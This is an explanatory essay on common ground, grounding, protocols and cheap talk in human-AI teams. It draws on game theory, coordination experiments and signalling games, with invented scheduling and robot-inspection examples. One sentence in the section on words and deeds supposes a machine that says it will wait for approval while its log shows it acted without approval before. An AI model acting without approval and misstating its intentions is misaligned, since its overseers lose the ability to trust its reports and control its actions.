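# Common ground and shared communication protocols in human-AI teamwork

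## Common ground, messages and protocols: the basic concepts

Common ground is the knowledge, assumptions and vocabulary that partners share and believe they share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), the philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term to the study of language in lectures in 1967. Psychologists later used it to explain how people coordinate in conversation. It matters for teams of people and AI systems because much of their coordination happens through messages such as instructions, questions, warnings and status reports. A message helps the team only if the receiver understands what the sender meant, and that depends on what they already share.

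An invented example shows this dependence. Ruth has a client call at 2 p.m. and a train at 3, and she types to her AI scheduling assistant: "Move the call forward an hour." She means 1 p.m. The assistant moves the call to 3 p.m., sends the client a new invitation and replies "Done." Ruth discovers the mistake at 1 p.m., when she joins the call and the client isn't there. English speakers use "forward" to mean both earlier and later, and Ruth's message doesn't make clear which she means.

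Ruth is the sender here, the one who produces the message, and the assistant is the receiver, which interprets it and acts. The message is the typed sentence, and the action is the change to the calendar. Each side also has private information, which the other lacks. Ruth knows about the train, and the assistant has access to the client's free hours. Intentions are private information too, and Ruth was trying to convey her intention to talk at 1 p.m. When the assistant replies "Done", it becomes the sender and Ruth becomes the receiver.

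The reply "Done" fits both readings of "forward", so she could not tell from it which one had been taken. The result is an undetected misunderstanding, in which the parties read a message differently and neither notices before acting. By contrast, Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, borrow a Marx Brothers joke in which Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where. "Meet" also has two readings, but Chico's answer immediately reveals which one he took.

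### When everyone wants the same outcome

Ruth and the assistant had no conflict of interest. In game theory, a game is a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In a common-interest game, all parties receive the same payoff, so only information and coordination can fail. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on cooperation among people and machines, uses a slightly looser definition of pure common interest, which requires only that whenever one party's payoff rises, the others' rise too.

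Suppose the assistant books the call for 1 or 3 p.m., and Ruth dials in at one of those times. If both choose 1, each gets a payoff of 2. If both choose 3, each gets 1, because Ruth has to talk from the train. If they choose different times, each gets 0. Both matching choices are equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Only the 1 p.m. call is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Because the two share the same payoff, the Pareto-optimal outcome is the one with the highest payoff. In the actual case, Ruth and the assistant reached neither equilibrium.

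Nobody in a common-interest game gains by lying, so the receiver has reason to believe messages even when they are cheap talk, meaning that sending them neither lowers the sender's payoff nor commits anyone to anything. Real human-AI teams only partly meet this condition. Dafoe and colleagues attribute pure common interest to a person and a machine when alignment has succeeded and the machine has the preferences the person intends. They regard this as an edge case among cooperation problems, but it is useful to study because communication failures are much easier to recognize when deception is ruled out.

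### What "common ground" refers to

Writers use "common ground" to mean different things, and the differences matter more when one partner is a machine.

For the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, common ground consists of propositions, which can be true or false. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) starts by defining the common ground of a conversation simply, as whatever its participants all believe, all believe that they all believe, and so on. He then relaxes this definition, because people can assume something temporarily or keep up a pretence that both of them recognise. In his later work, he bases common ground on acceptance, which means treating a proposition as true for the purposes of the conversation, with belief as the default case. If two engineers plan a repair as if the backup pump had failed, its failure is part of their common ground, whether or not either of them believes it.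 On this view, an assertion narrows the possibilities the partners still treat as open.

In Stalnaker's simple picture, a speaker presupposes what she believes to be common belief. If two partners presuppose different things, at least one of them has a false belief. But nothing in the logic guarantees that they will find out, because a group can lack a common belief without its being common belief that they lack it. Ruth, for example, wrongly took it for granted that "forward" meant earlier, and she had no evidence of her mistake until the call.

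The psychologists Clark and Brennan define common ground as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. In their account, people who do something together must coordinate both content and process. Two pianists playing a Mozart duet coordinate content by playing the same piece, and process by matching each other's entrances and loudness. To coordinate process, they update their common ground from moment to moment. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025), an encyclopedia entry, adds perceptions to the definition and distinguishes two sources of common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, so two paediatricians who know each other's profession can assume they share a great deal of medical knowledge. Personal common ground comes from experiences the partners have had together, above all in conversation.

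Dafoe and colleagues use the term "common ground" most broadly. Citing Stalnaker, they start from presumed background knowledge, in which they include a shared understanding of the physical world, a shared vocabulary and a shared representation of some relevant information. This definition would cover a data format that two programs use, or a code that two neural networks developed in training, even if no person can read it.

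The wide sense suits machines because it doesn't require settling whether software has beliefs. Clark, however, argues that chatbots have no biographies and share no community with people except that of English speakers, which limits the common ground anyone can establish with them. He writes that a nuclear physicist will wonder whether she can discuss quarks with a chatbot as she would with a colleague. This holds up better as a point about what a user can take for granted than as a description of what current language models can discuss, for which it would be too pessimistic. A system may have the whole vocabulary of particle physics, but a physicist using it for the first time cannot tell how much of that vocabulary she can rely on.

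### Shared information and common knowledge

Two parties can have the same information and still lack common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she emails them both in one message, her visit becomes common ground, and Fred can ask Barney where they should all have dinner without explaining himself.

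Common knowledge is the limiting case, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No one can work through an endless list of propositions. Even if people stop at four levels, Clark counts 30 propositions for two people, 120 for three and over 11,000 for ten.

A formulation that Clark takes from the philosopher David Lewis avoids the list. Suppose that Ken and Maggy agree aloud to meet at the British Museum at noon. Their agreement serves as a basis for common ground if it meets three conditions:

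- each of them knows that the agreement took place;
- the agreement indicates to each that they both know this;
- the agreement indicates to each that they both expect to meet there at noon.

Dafoe and colleagues also think the infinite definition is too strong for humans. They mention several ways to relax it, such as stopping after two or three levels or requiring confident belief (say, over 90%) instead of certainty.

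A calendar entry could serve as the basis for common ground between Ruth and the assistant if Ruth has it open in front of her, the assistant can also read it, and the assistant has just pointed it out to her. A reply of just "Done" would not be enough.

### Grounding in conversation and symbol grounding

Grounding means establishing, during an exchange, that the receiver has understood a message well enough to go on. The assistant could have done some of this by replying "So 3 p.m. instead of 2?", and Ruth would have caught the error in seconds.

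Researchers in AI and philosophy also speak of symbol grounding, which differs from conversational grounding. It concerns how a word or an internal symbol comes to be connected with the things it stands for. A robot that finds a red valve with its camera when someone types "red valve" has made that connection. It can still fail at conversational grounding, for instance if the room has two red valves and it never checks which one the operator meant. Learning language in childhood involves both kinds of grounding. Dafoe and colleagues describe how people spend their early years learning to ground language, so that they can use terms in ways their family and community understand, and they treat this as an investment that makes later communication easier.

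### Convention, protocol and literal content

Ruth's one sentence is enough to show how these three differ.

A convention, such as driving on the right, is a regularity in behaviour that works because everyone follows it, although another would have worked as well. According to Clark, Lewis argued in 1969 that languages rest on systems of conventions. English speakers say "dog" and French speakers say "chien", for example, and nothing about the animal favours either word. "Call" and "hour" in Ruth's message are conventional in the same way. "Forward" causes trouble because English has two conventions for it, and Ruth and the assistant each followed a different one.

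A protocol is a set of rules, known to both parties, for which messages they may send, what the messages mean and how to respond. Dafoe and colleagues similarly describe protocols for automated negotiation as fixing the syntax, the permitted messages and the semantics. A calendar protocol might accept only the command "move", an event number and a new starting time on the 24-hour clock, and require the receiver to send the new time back. Ruth would have had to write 13:00 under such a protocol, because it would not have accepted the word "forward".

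Literal content is what a message conveys by the explicit rules alone, before any inference about why the sender sent it. The literal content of Ruth's message is that the call should move by an hour, and the rules of English don't settle whether that means earlier or later. A colleague who knew about the train would have inferred which. People rely on such inferences all the time, sometimes to mean something quite remote from the literal content. Stalnaker, building on Grice, explains that once both sides recognise what a form of words standardly means, a speaker can use that recognition to mean something more, or something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a driver stopped for speeding says he is in a hurry and asks if there is any way to settle things right now. The literal content is a question, but he is also suggesting a bribe.

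### From conversation to work with machines

These ideas reached the design of automation largely through research on teams. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high school football. On their account, an activity is joint if the parties intend to work together and their actions depend on one another, which excludes two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms.

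Klein and colleagues name three requirements for coordination in such activity. Interpredictability means that each party can predict the others' actions with reasonable accuracy and takes care to be predictable in turn. Common ground is the pertinent knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, perhaps the most important basis for interpredictability. Directability means that the parties can deliberately change one another's actions as conditions and priorities change. Ruth's assistant was directable, since it acted on her instruction immediately, but it lacked common ground with her on one word, so its action was unpredictable to her.

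Klein and colleagues also use "common ground" in two senses, which can confuse readers. They first define it as something the parties share, then describe it as a process of testing, updating and repairing mutual understanding. It is clearer to call the process "grounding" and keep "common ground" for what it produces.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) applied these ideas to machines the same year in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They list the same three requirements and add a fourth, the Basic Compact, an often tacit agreement to work together and to repair faulty assumptions when they come to light. Their evidence came from systems such as the flight management computers of commercial jets, which in some situations left pilots wondering what the automation was doing and what it would do next. They thought that software agents might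 one day join a team roughly as a young child or a novice can, with a brittle and literal-minded grasp of language. That forecast about language long predates today's language models and is now dated, but the requirements do not depend on it.

Sixteen years later, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* listed communication as one of four capabilities that cooperation needs, and suggested that common ground may be hardest to develop between humans and machines. For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who work on systems built on language models. They found a recurring pattern in these accounts: the exchange looks like a partnership, but the user has to work out what went wrong and reconstruct the missing assumptions. The study did not set out to measure performance, and 16 interviews cannot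 show how frequent the pattern is, but they do show that people who build these systems recognise the problem.

### The claim to test

Dafoe and colleagues' central claim is that communication requires common ground, even in the easiest case they can construct. In that case, two parties have pure common interest, similar background knowledge and an unlimited channel, and each has some private information that would help the other. They write: "With no common ground, all signals will be meaningless." They add that more complex messages need more common ground. They support these claims with an argument and illustrations. A receiver who doesn't know what the terms in a message refer to can't understand it or use it to guide action. Scuba divers use a small set of hand signs with one precise meaning each, while American Sign Language is as ambiguous and open-ended as any spoken language and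 serves a far wider range of purposes.

Part of this claim is close to true by definition. If any shared rule for reading signals counts as common ground, then signals without common ground have no agreed reading, and no experiment could show otherwise. Experiments can test further questions, such as whether partners must have common ground before they start or can build it by exchanging signals, and how much they lose when they have most of it but not all. Ruth and the assistant were in that last situation. Her message made sense to the assistant because they shared nearly all of English, but a gap of one word was enough to spoil the result.

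The claim also depends on what "complex" means. It is plausible if complexity refers to how much the receiver has to infer beyond what the words supply, but it cannot be about message length. Klein and colleagues give the example of a relay race, in which the incoming runner calls "stick" and the runner ahead reaches back a hand for the baton. This one-word message works only because the two runners share a routine in which the word has exactly one use. A full sentence making the same request would be longer but require less common ground. If complexity means how much the receiver has to infer, the claim predicts that, between partners with the same interests and the same channel, errors should increase as the sender leaves more unsaid and the two share less.

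## What messages add to watching a partner act

A receiver has to understand a message before it can help, but even then it may add little. Partners who work side by side can often manage without talking, because each can see what the other does and adjust. We can measure what talking adds by comparing a team that can talk with one that can only watch, assuming for now that receivers understand every message exactly as the sender meant it.

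Messages let partners share private information, so that each can also act on what the other knows. They also help partners settle on one of several stable outcomes, which can be difficult even when both have all the facts. Partners can do some of both by watching each other act, but usually more slowly.

### Pooling what each partner knows

Dafoe and colleagues remark that two people who want to meet do better to compare calendars than to guess when the other might be free. Suppose that Omar, a technician, and an inspection robot have to examine a boiler together. Every week, Omar is free Monday to Wednesday and the robot Wednesday to Friday, so only Wednesday suits both. Neither can see the other's calendar. Each goes to the boiler on one of their free days every week, and at the weekend both check a log of who came when.

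Suppose each goes on a day that the log has shown to be shared or, if there is no such day, picks at random a free day not yet tried. In the first week, each has a one-in-three chance of picking Wednesday, so they meet with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If they miss each other, the delay depends on which day each one went.

- **Exactly one of them picks Wednesday (probability 4/9).** Say Omar does, and the robot comes on Thursday. The log now shows the robot that Omar is free on Wednesday, so it goes then in week two. Omar has learned only that the robot can come on Thursdays, when he is busy, so he moves on to Monday or Tuesday. He finds the robot's Wednesday visit in the log afterwards, and they meet in week three.
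- **Neither picks Wednesday (probability 4/9).** Each has two untried days left, one of which is Wednesday. In week two they both pick it with probability 1/4 and meet. With probability 1/4 neither picks it, so it is the only untried day left for both, and they meet in week three. With probability 1/2 just one of them picks it, and the same near miss as before delays the meeting until week four.

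| Week in which they meet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 2/9 |

Without messages, Omar and the robot take an average of 26/9 weeks, or about 2.9, to meet. If Omar can send the robot his three free days and the robot can reply "Wednesday", they meet in the first week. Without the reply, the robot would go on Wednesday but Omar would still be guessing, so they would meet in week one with probability 1/3 and otherwise in week two, an average of 5/3 weeks.

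The simple rule works poorly, and cleverer watchers could do better. Suppose both know they have exactly one day in common, and imagine the five weekdays in a circle, with Friday next to Monday. Any three weekdays then include exactly one "middle" day, which is the same number of steps from each of the other two. Tuesday is the middle day of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and also of Tuesday, Thursday and Friday, because Thursday and Friday are each two steps from it.

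If both partners go on their middle day in week one, Omar goes on Tuesday and the robot on Thursday. A Tuesday visit fits only the two calendars just listed. The robot can rule out the second, which would share two days with its own calendar, so Omar must have the first and the shared day is Wednesday. Omar can reach the same conclusion from the robot's Thursday visit, and they meet in week two. If all the calendars that fit the description are equally likely, partners who use this rule meet in week one a third of the time and in week two otherwise, which again averages 5/3 weeks. No rule for watching can beat that, because at the start each of Omar's three free days is equally likely to be the shared one and he can go on only one of them.

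But the middle-day rule works only if both partners use it and each knows that the other does. The robot can then learn about Monday and Wednesday from Omar's visit on Tuesday, while a partner who had never heard of the rule would learn only that he came on Tuesday. Omar and the robot would have a protocol in which visits serve as messages, much as experienced players of the card game Hanabi use their moves to inform each other. They would still have to agree on it somehow before the first week.

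### The general case

Computer scientists describe teams of this kind with a model called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world is in some state that no agent sees completely. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. The team then receives a shared reward, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions, and the state changes. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far.

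Without messages, each agent's policy can use only that agent's own observations. V(separate) is the highest expected total reward the team can reach this way. Agents could instead send each new observation to all the others before anyone acts. If the messages don't reduce the reward, leave nothing out, arrive in time and mean the same to everyone, each agent has the whole team's observations. One joint policy can then choose all the actions from the pooled history, as if a single decision-maker controlled every agent. V(pooled) is the highest expected total reward in this case.

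V(pooled) is never lower than V(separate), because agents with pooled information could ignore what the others sent and act as before. No message can give the team more information than its members have observed between them, so V(pooled) − V(separate) is the most that any system of messages could add by pooling observations.

Suppose Omar and the robot have only one week, and a meeting is worth 1 and a miss 0. With the best shared rule and no messages, they meet a third of the time, so V(separate) is 1/3. V(pooled) is 1, so messages can add at most 2/3. Comparing messages with random guessing, which succeeds one time in nine, would put the gain at 8/9, but a better rule could have produced part of that gain without messages. Experiments that compare a talking team with a silent one can inflate the estimated value of messages in the same way if the silent team has had no chance to develop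 good habits.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011), an extended version of a 2002 conference paper, analyses theories of teamwork using a model of this family that includes communication. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) attaches a penalty to direct messages and distinguishes three ways in which agents come to share information. They can communicate directly, in a language added for the purpose, as with Omar's list. They can communicate indirectly, when what one agent observes depends on what another has done, as with the log. They can also all observe some feature of the world that none of them controls, as they would with a snowstorm that closes the site on Monday.

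Agents that pool all their information must still follow the same joint policy. If two joint policies are equally good and each agent picks a different one, the team can fail.

### Choosing between stable outcomes

The Stag Hunt is the standard example of this difficulty. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, two players each choose Stag or Hare without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

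| | Partner chooses Stag | Partner chooses Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Lifting a heavy pump has this structure. Two partners can move it together, but one who lifts alone gets hurt, and one who doesn't lift neither gains nor loses. Both players prefer the same outcome, but the game is not quite a common-interest game as defined earlier, because a lone stag hunter loses 1.2 while the partner loses nothing.

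Both Stag–Stag and Hare–Hare are equilibria. If p is the probability that the partner chooses Stag, choosing Stag has an expected payoff of p − 1.2(1 − p), and choosing Hare has a payoff of 0. Stag is therefore the better choice only if p is above 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. A player with no idea what the partner will do might put p at one half and choose Hare. Game theorists therefore call Hare–Hare risk-dominant, although Stag–Stag gives both players a higher payoff. Ruth and her assistant had an easier problem, because with their payoffs 1 p.m. was the better choice for either of them as long as the other chose it with a probability above one third.

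The players in a Stag Hunt already know all the payoffs, so the only useful thing they can tell each other is what they intend to do. If the first player says "Stag" and the second believes it, the second player's best choice is Stag, which makes Stag the first player's best choice too. The first player then has no reason to go back on the announcement, although nothing enforces it. The economist Joseph Farrell called such an announcement self-committing.

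Talk does not remove the Hare–Hare equilibrium, because both players can still ignore what they hear. Equilibrium analysis alone therefore doesn't predict whether messages will help. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that economists are wrong both when they assume that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and when they assume that nobody should ever believe it.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a more specific objection in 1990. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) describes the game behind it. With the choices renamed Stag and Hare, both players get 9 if they both choose Stag and 7 if they both choose Hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose Stag gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who has decided on Hare still wants his partner to choose Stag, because that raises his own payoff from 7 to 8. He will say "Stag" whatever he intends, so Aumann concludes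 that the receiver learns nothing about his plans from the message.

"Stag" is still self-committing in Aumann's game, but it is not what Farrell and Rabin call self-signaling. A message is self-signaling if the sender wants the receiver to act on it only when it is true. The objection has less force in the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, where Hare yields 0 whatever the partner does. A player who intends to choose Hare neither gains nor loses there by luring the partner into choosing Stag, so the payoffs give him no reason to be honest. In a strict common-interest game such as Ruth's, he would have a reason to be honest, because misleading the partner would lower his own payoff too.

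Farrell also partly answered Aumann's objection. He found it compelling if a player decides what to do before deciding what to say, but thought it much less clear if the player speaks first and decides afterwards, because a player who expects to be believed does best to keep his word.

### What happened when people played these games

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in coordination games*, tested the effect of messages in a game with a safe choice and a risky one. The safe choice paid 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky choice paid 1,000 points if the partner also took it and nothing otherwise, so it was worth taking only if the partner was at least 80% likely to take it too. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players took the risky choice 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could announce an intention and 90% when both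 could.

Two-way messages may work better because a lone sender gets no reply. After announcing the risky choice, she still has to guess whether the receiver believed her, and if she doubts it, the safe choice is better for her too. If the receiver also announces the risky choice, that removes most of her doubt.

Two-way messages are not always better than one-way messages, though. Cooper and colleagues also tested games with an added cooperative strategy. In these games, one-way messages increased play of the efficient equilibrium, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures. Charness describes a game in which two players want to end up in the same place but each prefers a different one. A single announcement settles where they go, but if both announce at once, they can name different places.

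Clark, Kay and Sefton tested Aumann's objection in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997). They recruited 160 people in Manchester, who each played ten rounds against changing opponents. One game used the payoffs just described, where the safe choice always paid 800. In the other, the safe choice paid 700 if the partner also played safe and 900 if the partner took the risk, so every player had a reason to encourage the partner to take the risk. In the conditions with messages, both players announced at the same time what they intended to do.

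| | Fixed safe payoff, silent | Fixed safe payoff, with messages | Safe payoff depends on partner, silent | Safe payoff depends on partner, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient outcome | 2% | 70% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Mismatched choices | 30% | 13.5% | 27% | 47% |

Players announced the risky choice about equally often in both games. After both partners had announced it, players made that choice over 96% of the time in the game with the fixed safe payoff, but less than half the time in the other. In this second game, mismatches became more common when players could send messages, because some acted on announcements that their partners did not honour. The second game is also slightly riskier, since the risky choice is worth making only if the partner is at least 87.5% likely to make it too, compared with 80% in the first. But people played the two games almost identically without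 messages, so this difference probably explains little of the gap.

Charness got a very different result in Barcelona. Most of his 252 participants played variants of Aumann's game in which one partner could mark an intention on a slip of paper. Pairs reached the efficient outcome 86% of the time with slips and 16% without them. When he repeated the test with the payoffs from the second Manchester game, the rate was 84%, compared with 18.5% in Manchester. He suggested several reasons for the difference, including that simultaneous announcements are harder to interpret than single ones, that a written note seems more sincere than a computer message, and that students in the two cities expected different things of one another. He could not decide between them.

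To test Farrell's reply, Charness made some senders choose their action before writing the slip, and told everyone so. The efficient outcome fell to 38%. Of the six groups that played this way, two settled almost entirely on the efficient choice, two on the safe one, and two remained mixed. The order doesn't affect the payoffs, so the drop suggests that people reason differently about a message when they know the sender has already acted. It also suggests that a listener with some reason to suspect the speaker's motives would treat an announcement such as "I'm about to lift" differently from a report such as "I've started lifting".

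Together, the two experiments support a weaker version of Aumann's claim. The comparison within the Manchester laboratory shows that a sender's motive to mislead can destroy much of a message's value. But it doesn't always do so, and the payoffs alone don't determine how much of that value remains.

### Talking compared with watching

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared sending messages with watching a partner's past behaviour, which none of the experiments above did. It ran 13 sessions with 20 people each, mainly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Most sessions covered three games, and the rest left out at least one. Each game lasted ten rounds, with a new partner every round. In some sessions, one player in each pair could send a message naming the action they intended to take. In others, one player could see what their partner had done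 in the previous round with somebody else. In the control sessions, players learned nothing about their partners.

One game was a Stag Hunt in which choosing Hare gave a payoff of 55 whatever the other player chose. Another was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. The third was Chicken, which resembles two drivers heading towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve. The efficiency figures in the table run from 0, the lowest joint payoff the game allows, to 1, the highest.

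| Game | Efficiency, control | Efficiency, messages | Efficiency, observation | Messages that matched the action taken | Previous actions that matched the action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 89% | 80% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 63% | 72% |
| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 54% | 67% |

Messages helped more than observation in the Stag Hunt, the game in which players had the least reason to lie. With these payoffs, choosing Stag is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 75% likely to choose it. In the control sessions, partners chose it about 60% of the time, too rarely to justify the risk. Players who announced Stag chose it 92% of the time, and players who had chosen Stag in the previous round repeated it 87% of the time when their partner had seen that choice. Either kind of information was enough to justify choosing Stag, but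 partners trusted messages more. They chose Stag 98% of the time after a Stag message and 83% of the time after seeing a Stag choice.

The difference was even larger when the message or past action was Hare. Only 13% of receivers chose Stag after a message announcing Hare, but 56% did after seeing that their partner had chosen Hare last time, and most of those partners chose Hare again. A past action is hard to interpret because the player chose it for its payoff in an earlier round with a different partner, and may not have meant it as a signal. A message is about the current round and serves only as a signal. Messages also let players break a bad pattern, since someone who chose Hare last time can announce Stag now.

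Messages also helped partners coordinate their choices. In the talking sessions, partners made the same choice 84% of the time. Had they chosen independently, they would have matched 72% of the time, because people chose Stag so often. With observation, partners matched 67% of the time, compared with 63% expected from independent choices, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The ranking of messages and observation is tentative. In the Stag Hunt, payoffs were significantly higher with messages than in the control sessions, but the difference between messages and observation was not significant at the 5% level in any of the three games. The Stag Hunt results also come from only three sessions per condition. Observation was limited to one earlier choice the partner had made with someone else, whereas colleagues who work together for months see far more of each other. Messages had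 the advantage of being almost impossible to misunderstand, because senders could only pick one of two labels that everyone could see on the screen.

### Where watching does better

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, a partner's previous action predicted the next one better than a message did, as Duffy and Feltovich had expected. A player who plans to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma wants the partner to cooperate, so the player loses nothing by promising to cooperate and may gain. Past actions are credible because the player really took them and accepted the consequences. About half of the players who promised to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma kept the promise, which is more than pure self-interest would explain, but too few to make the promises reliable. In the Barcelona version of the same game, Charness found that 79% of senders announced the cooperative move, but only about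 one in eight of those made it.

Bracht and Feltovich report a similar contrast in a trust game, where an investor decides whether to rely on an allocator who can later keep the proceeds. Letting investors see the allocator's previous decision raised cooperation substantially, but messages from the allocator had little effect.

People often see both a partner's messages and its actions, and the two can disagree. *Words, Deeds and Lies*, a follow-up experiment by Duffy and Feltovich, let receivers see a message together with the sender's previous action. In one condition they also saw the sender's previous message, which exposed past lies. Outcomes improved when all the signals pointed to the same action and got worse when they did not. A person working with a machine faces the same problem when the machine says it will wait for approval but its log shows that it went ahead without approval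 last time.

Unlike the Stag Hunt, these games involve conflicting interests. Dafoe and colleagues cite a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel for the general finding that cheap talk becomes more effective as the parties' preferences come closer together. Under pure conflict, each side should ignore any message the other would like to send. When interests conflict only partly, a listener may still have a motive to misunderstand. In Chicken, for instance, a driver who hears that the other intends to go straight may pretend to be deaf.

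The calendar example changes if Omar's interests diverge from those of the robot's owner. Suppose the robot belongs to a contractor who charges for every visit. A reply of "Thursday" would then earn the contractor an extra fee, so Omar would have good reason to check the log before believing it. When talk is not credible, Dafoe and colleagues point to costly signals, which are informative because they are too difficult to fake. Their example is a good grade in a hard course, from which an employer can learn more than from an applicant's praise of his own abilities.

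### When a message costs too much or comes too late

Even partners who want the same thing may do better not to communicate. If a message uses money, bandwidth or a colleague's attention, it is worth sending only when it improves the team's expected outcome by more than the value of what it uses. In the one-week version of the boiler inspection, exchanging calendars raises the chance of a meeting from 1/3 to 1, so the exchange is worthwhile only if the resources it uses are worth less than two thirds of the value of a meeting.

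Senders can save time by saying less. Dafoe and colleagues give the example "Let's carry this box into the lounge", which replaces a long series of instructions about how each person should move. The sentence can be short because the listeners can work out the movements themselves and adapt if a chair is in the way. A complete set of instructions might be wrong by the time it arrived.

Delay has a similar effect. The result about pooled information requires every observation to arrive before the next action, and a later message may describe a situation that has changed. Dafoe and colleagues mention NASA's Perseverance rover, whose signals take 3 to 23 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, depending on the planets' positions. Engineers cannot steer it around a rock in real time, so they send general guidance and the rover navigates partly on its own. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic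 messages could take more than 12 hours to process, so Washington and Moscow installed a hotline afterwards. The slower the channel, the more each partner has to decide alone and rely on what it already knows about the others' plans.

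## What happens when sender and receiver use different codes

So far, every comparison of talking with watching has assumed that the receiver reads a message as the sender meant it. Ruth and her assistant had not agreed on what one word meant, but two partners can also disagree about a whole set of messages. The simplest way to see how much this hurts their teamwork is to study a game small enough that we can count all the possible rules for using signals.

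### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis described a signaling game in 1969. The world is in one of several states. The sender sees the state and picks one of a fixed set of signals. The receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players want the receiver to choose it, so this is a common-interest game.

Suppose the inspection robot is in the boiler room and can read the pressure, which is either high or low. Omar stands outside at a valve, which he should open if the pressure is high and close if it is low. The robot can flash a lamp once or twice.

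The sender's rule f gives a signal for each state, and the receiver's rule g gives an act for each signal. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, and let u(s, a) be 1 if a is the correct act in state s and 0 otherwise. Then:

Expected success = Σₛ p(s) · u(s, g(f(s)))

The probability that Omar acts correctly is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which the robot's signal leads him to choose the correct act.

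If high and low pressure are equally likely, two codes work perfectly as long as both partners use the same one. One flash can mean high and two flashes low, or the other way round. If the partners use different codes, the receiver misreads every message.

| | Omar reads one flash as high | Omar reads one flash as low |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot flashes once for high** | 1 | 0 |
| **Robot flashes once for low** | 0 | 1 |

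If the robot instead flashed once whatever the pressure, Omar would learn nothing from the lamp and would be right half the time. Opposite codes are worse, because Omar trusts the lamp and chooses the wrong act.

More generally, suppose there are n equally likely states, n signals and n acts, and each partner independently picks a one-to-one code at random. Whatever signal the robot sends, Omar is equally likely to have attached any of the n acts to it, so he is right with probability 1/n. On average, he would do just as well by guessing without a signal.

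If some states are more likely than others, independently chosen codes are less accurate than always guessing the most likely state. Suppose the pressure is low nine days out of ten. If Omar ignores the lamp and always closes the valve, he will be right 90% of the time. With independently chosen codes, he would be right half the time, because the chance that the codes match does not depend on how common each state is.

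The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A pair with opposite codes for two states is wrong every day until one of them changes, while someone who guesses afresh each day is right on some days. With five states, two random codes agree on every signal in only 1 case out of 120, and disagree on every signal in 44. Opposite codes for two states still carry information, so if Omar finds out that he has been wrong every time, he can reverse his reading and be right from then on. He can't do this if the robot always flashes once, because that signal carries no information.

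### Two ways of numbering the days

Mismatched codes can also produce an exchange that looks successful. Suppose Omar is again free from Monday to Wednesday, but the robot is now free on Monday, Thursday and Friday, so they share only Monday. This time they exchange their free days as numbers. Omar counts Monday as day 1. The robot's software counts from 0, as many programming languages do, so Monday is day 0.

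| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Robot's numbers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Omar sends "1, 2, 3". The robot reads this as Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, is free on Thursday, and replies "3". Omar reads the reply as Wednesday, one of the days he offered. He goes to the boiler on Wednesday and the robot goes on Thursday, though both were free on Monday.

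Neither of them has any reason to suspect a problem, because the robot has found a day that seems to suit both and Omar has received a number from his own list. The same thing would happen whichever three weekdays the robot had free, since any three weekdays overlap with any other three. The robot will always find a day that it takes to be shared, reply with one of Omar's numbers, and arrive a day after him. Picking free days at random would have brought them together one week in nine.

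The mismatch would show only if Omar were free on a Friday, because he would then send a "5", which stands for no day in the robot's code. Six of the ten possible sets of three weekdays include Friday, so the mismatch would go unnoticed in the other four. A reply in the code they read differently can't reveal the mismatch, but Omar would have noticed it at once if the robot had repeated its choice as "Thursday".

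### Cat and Dog: when a signal is worth the risk

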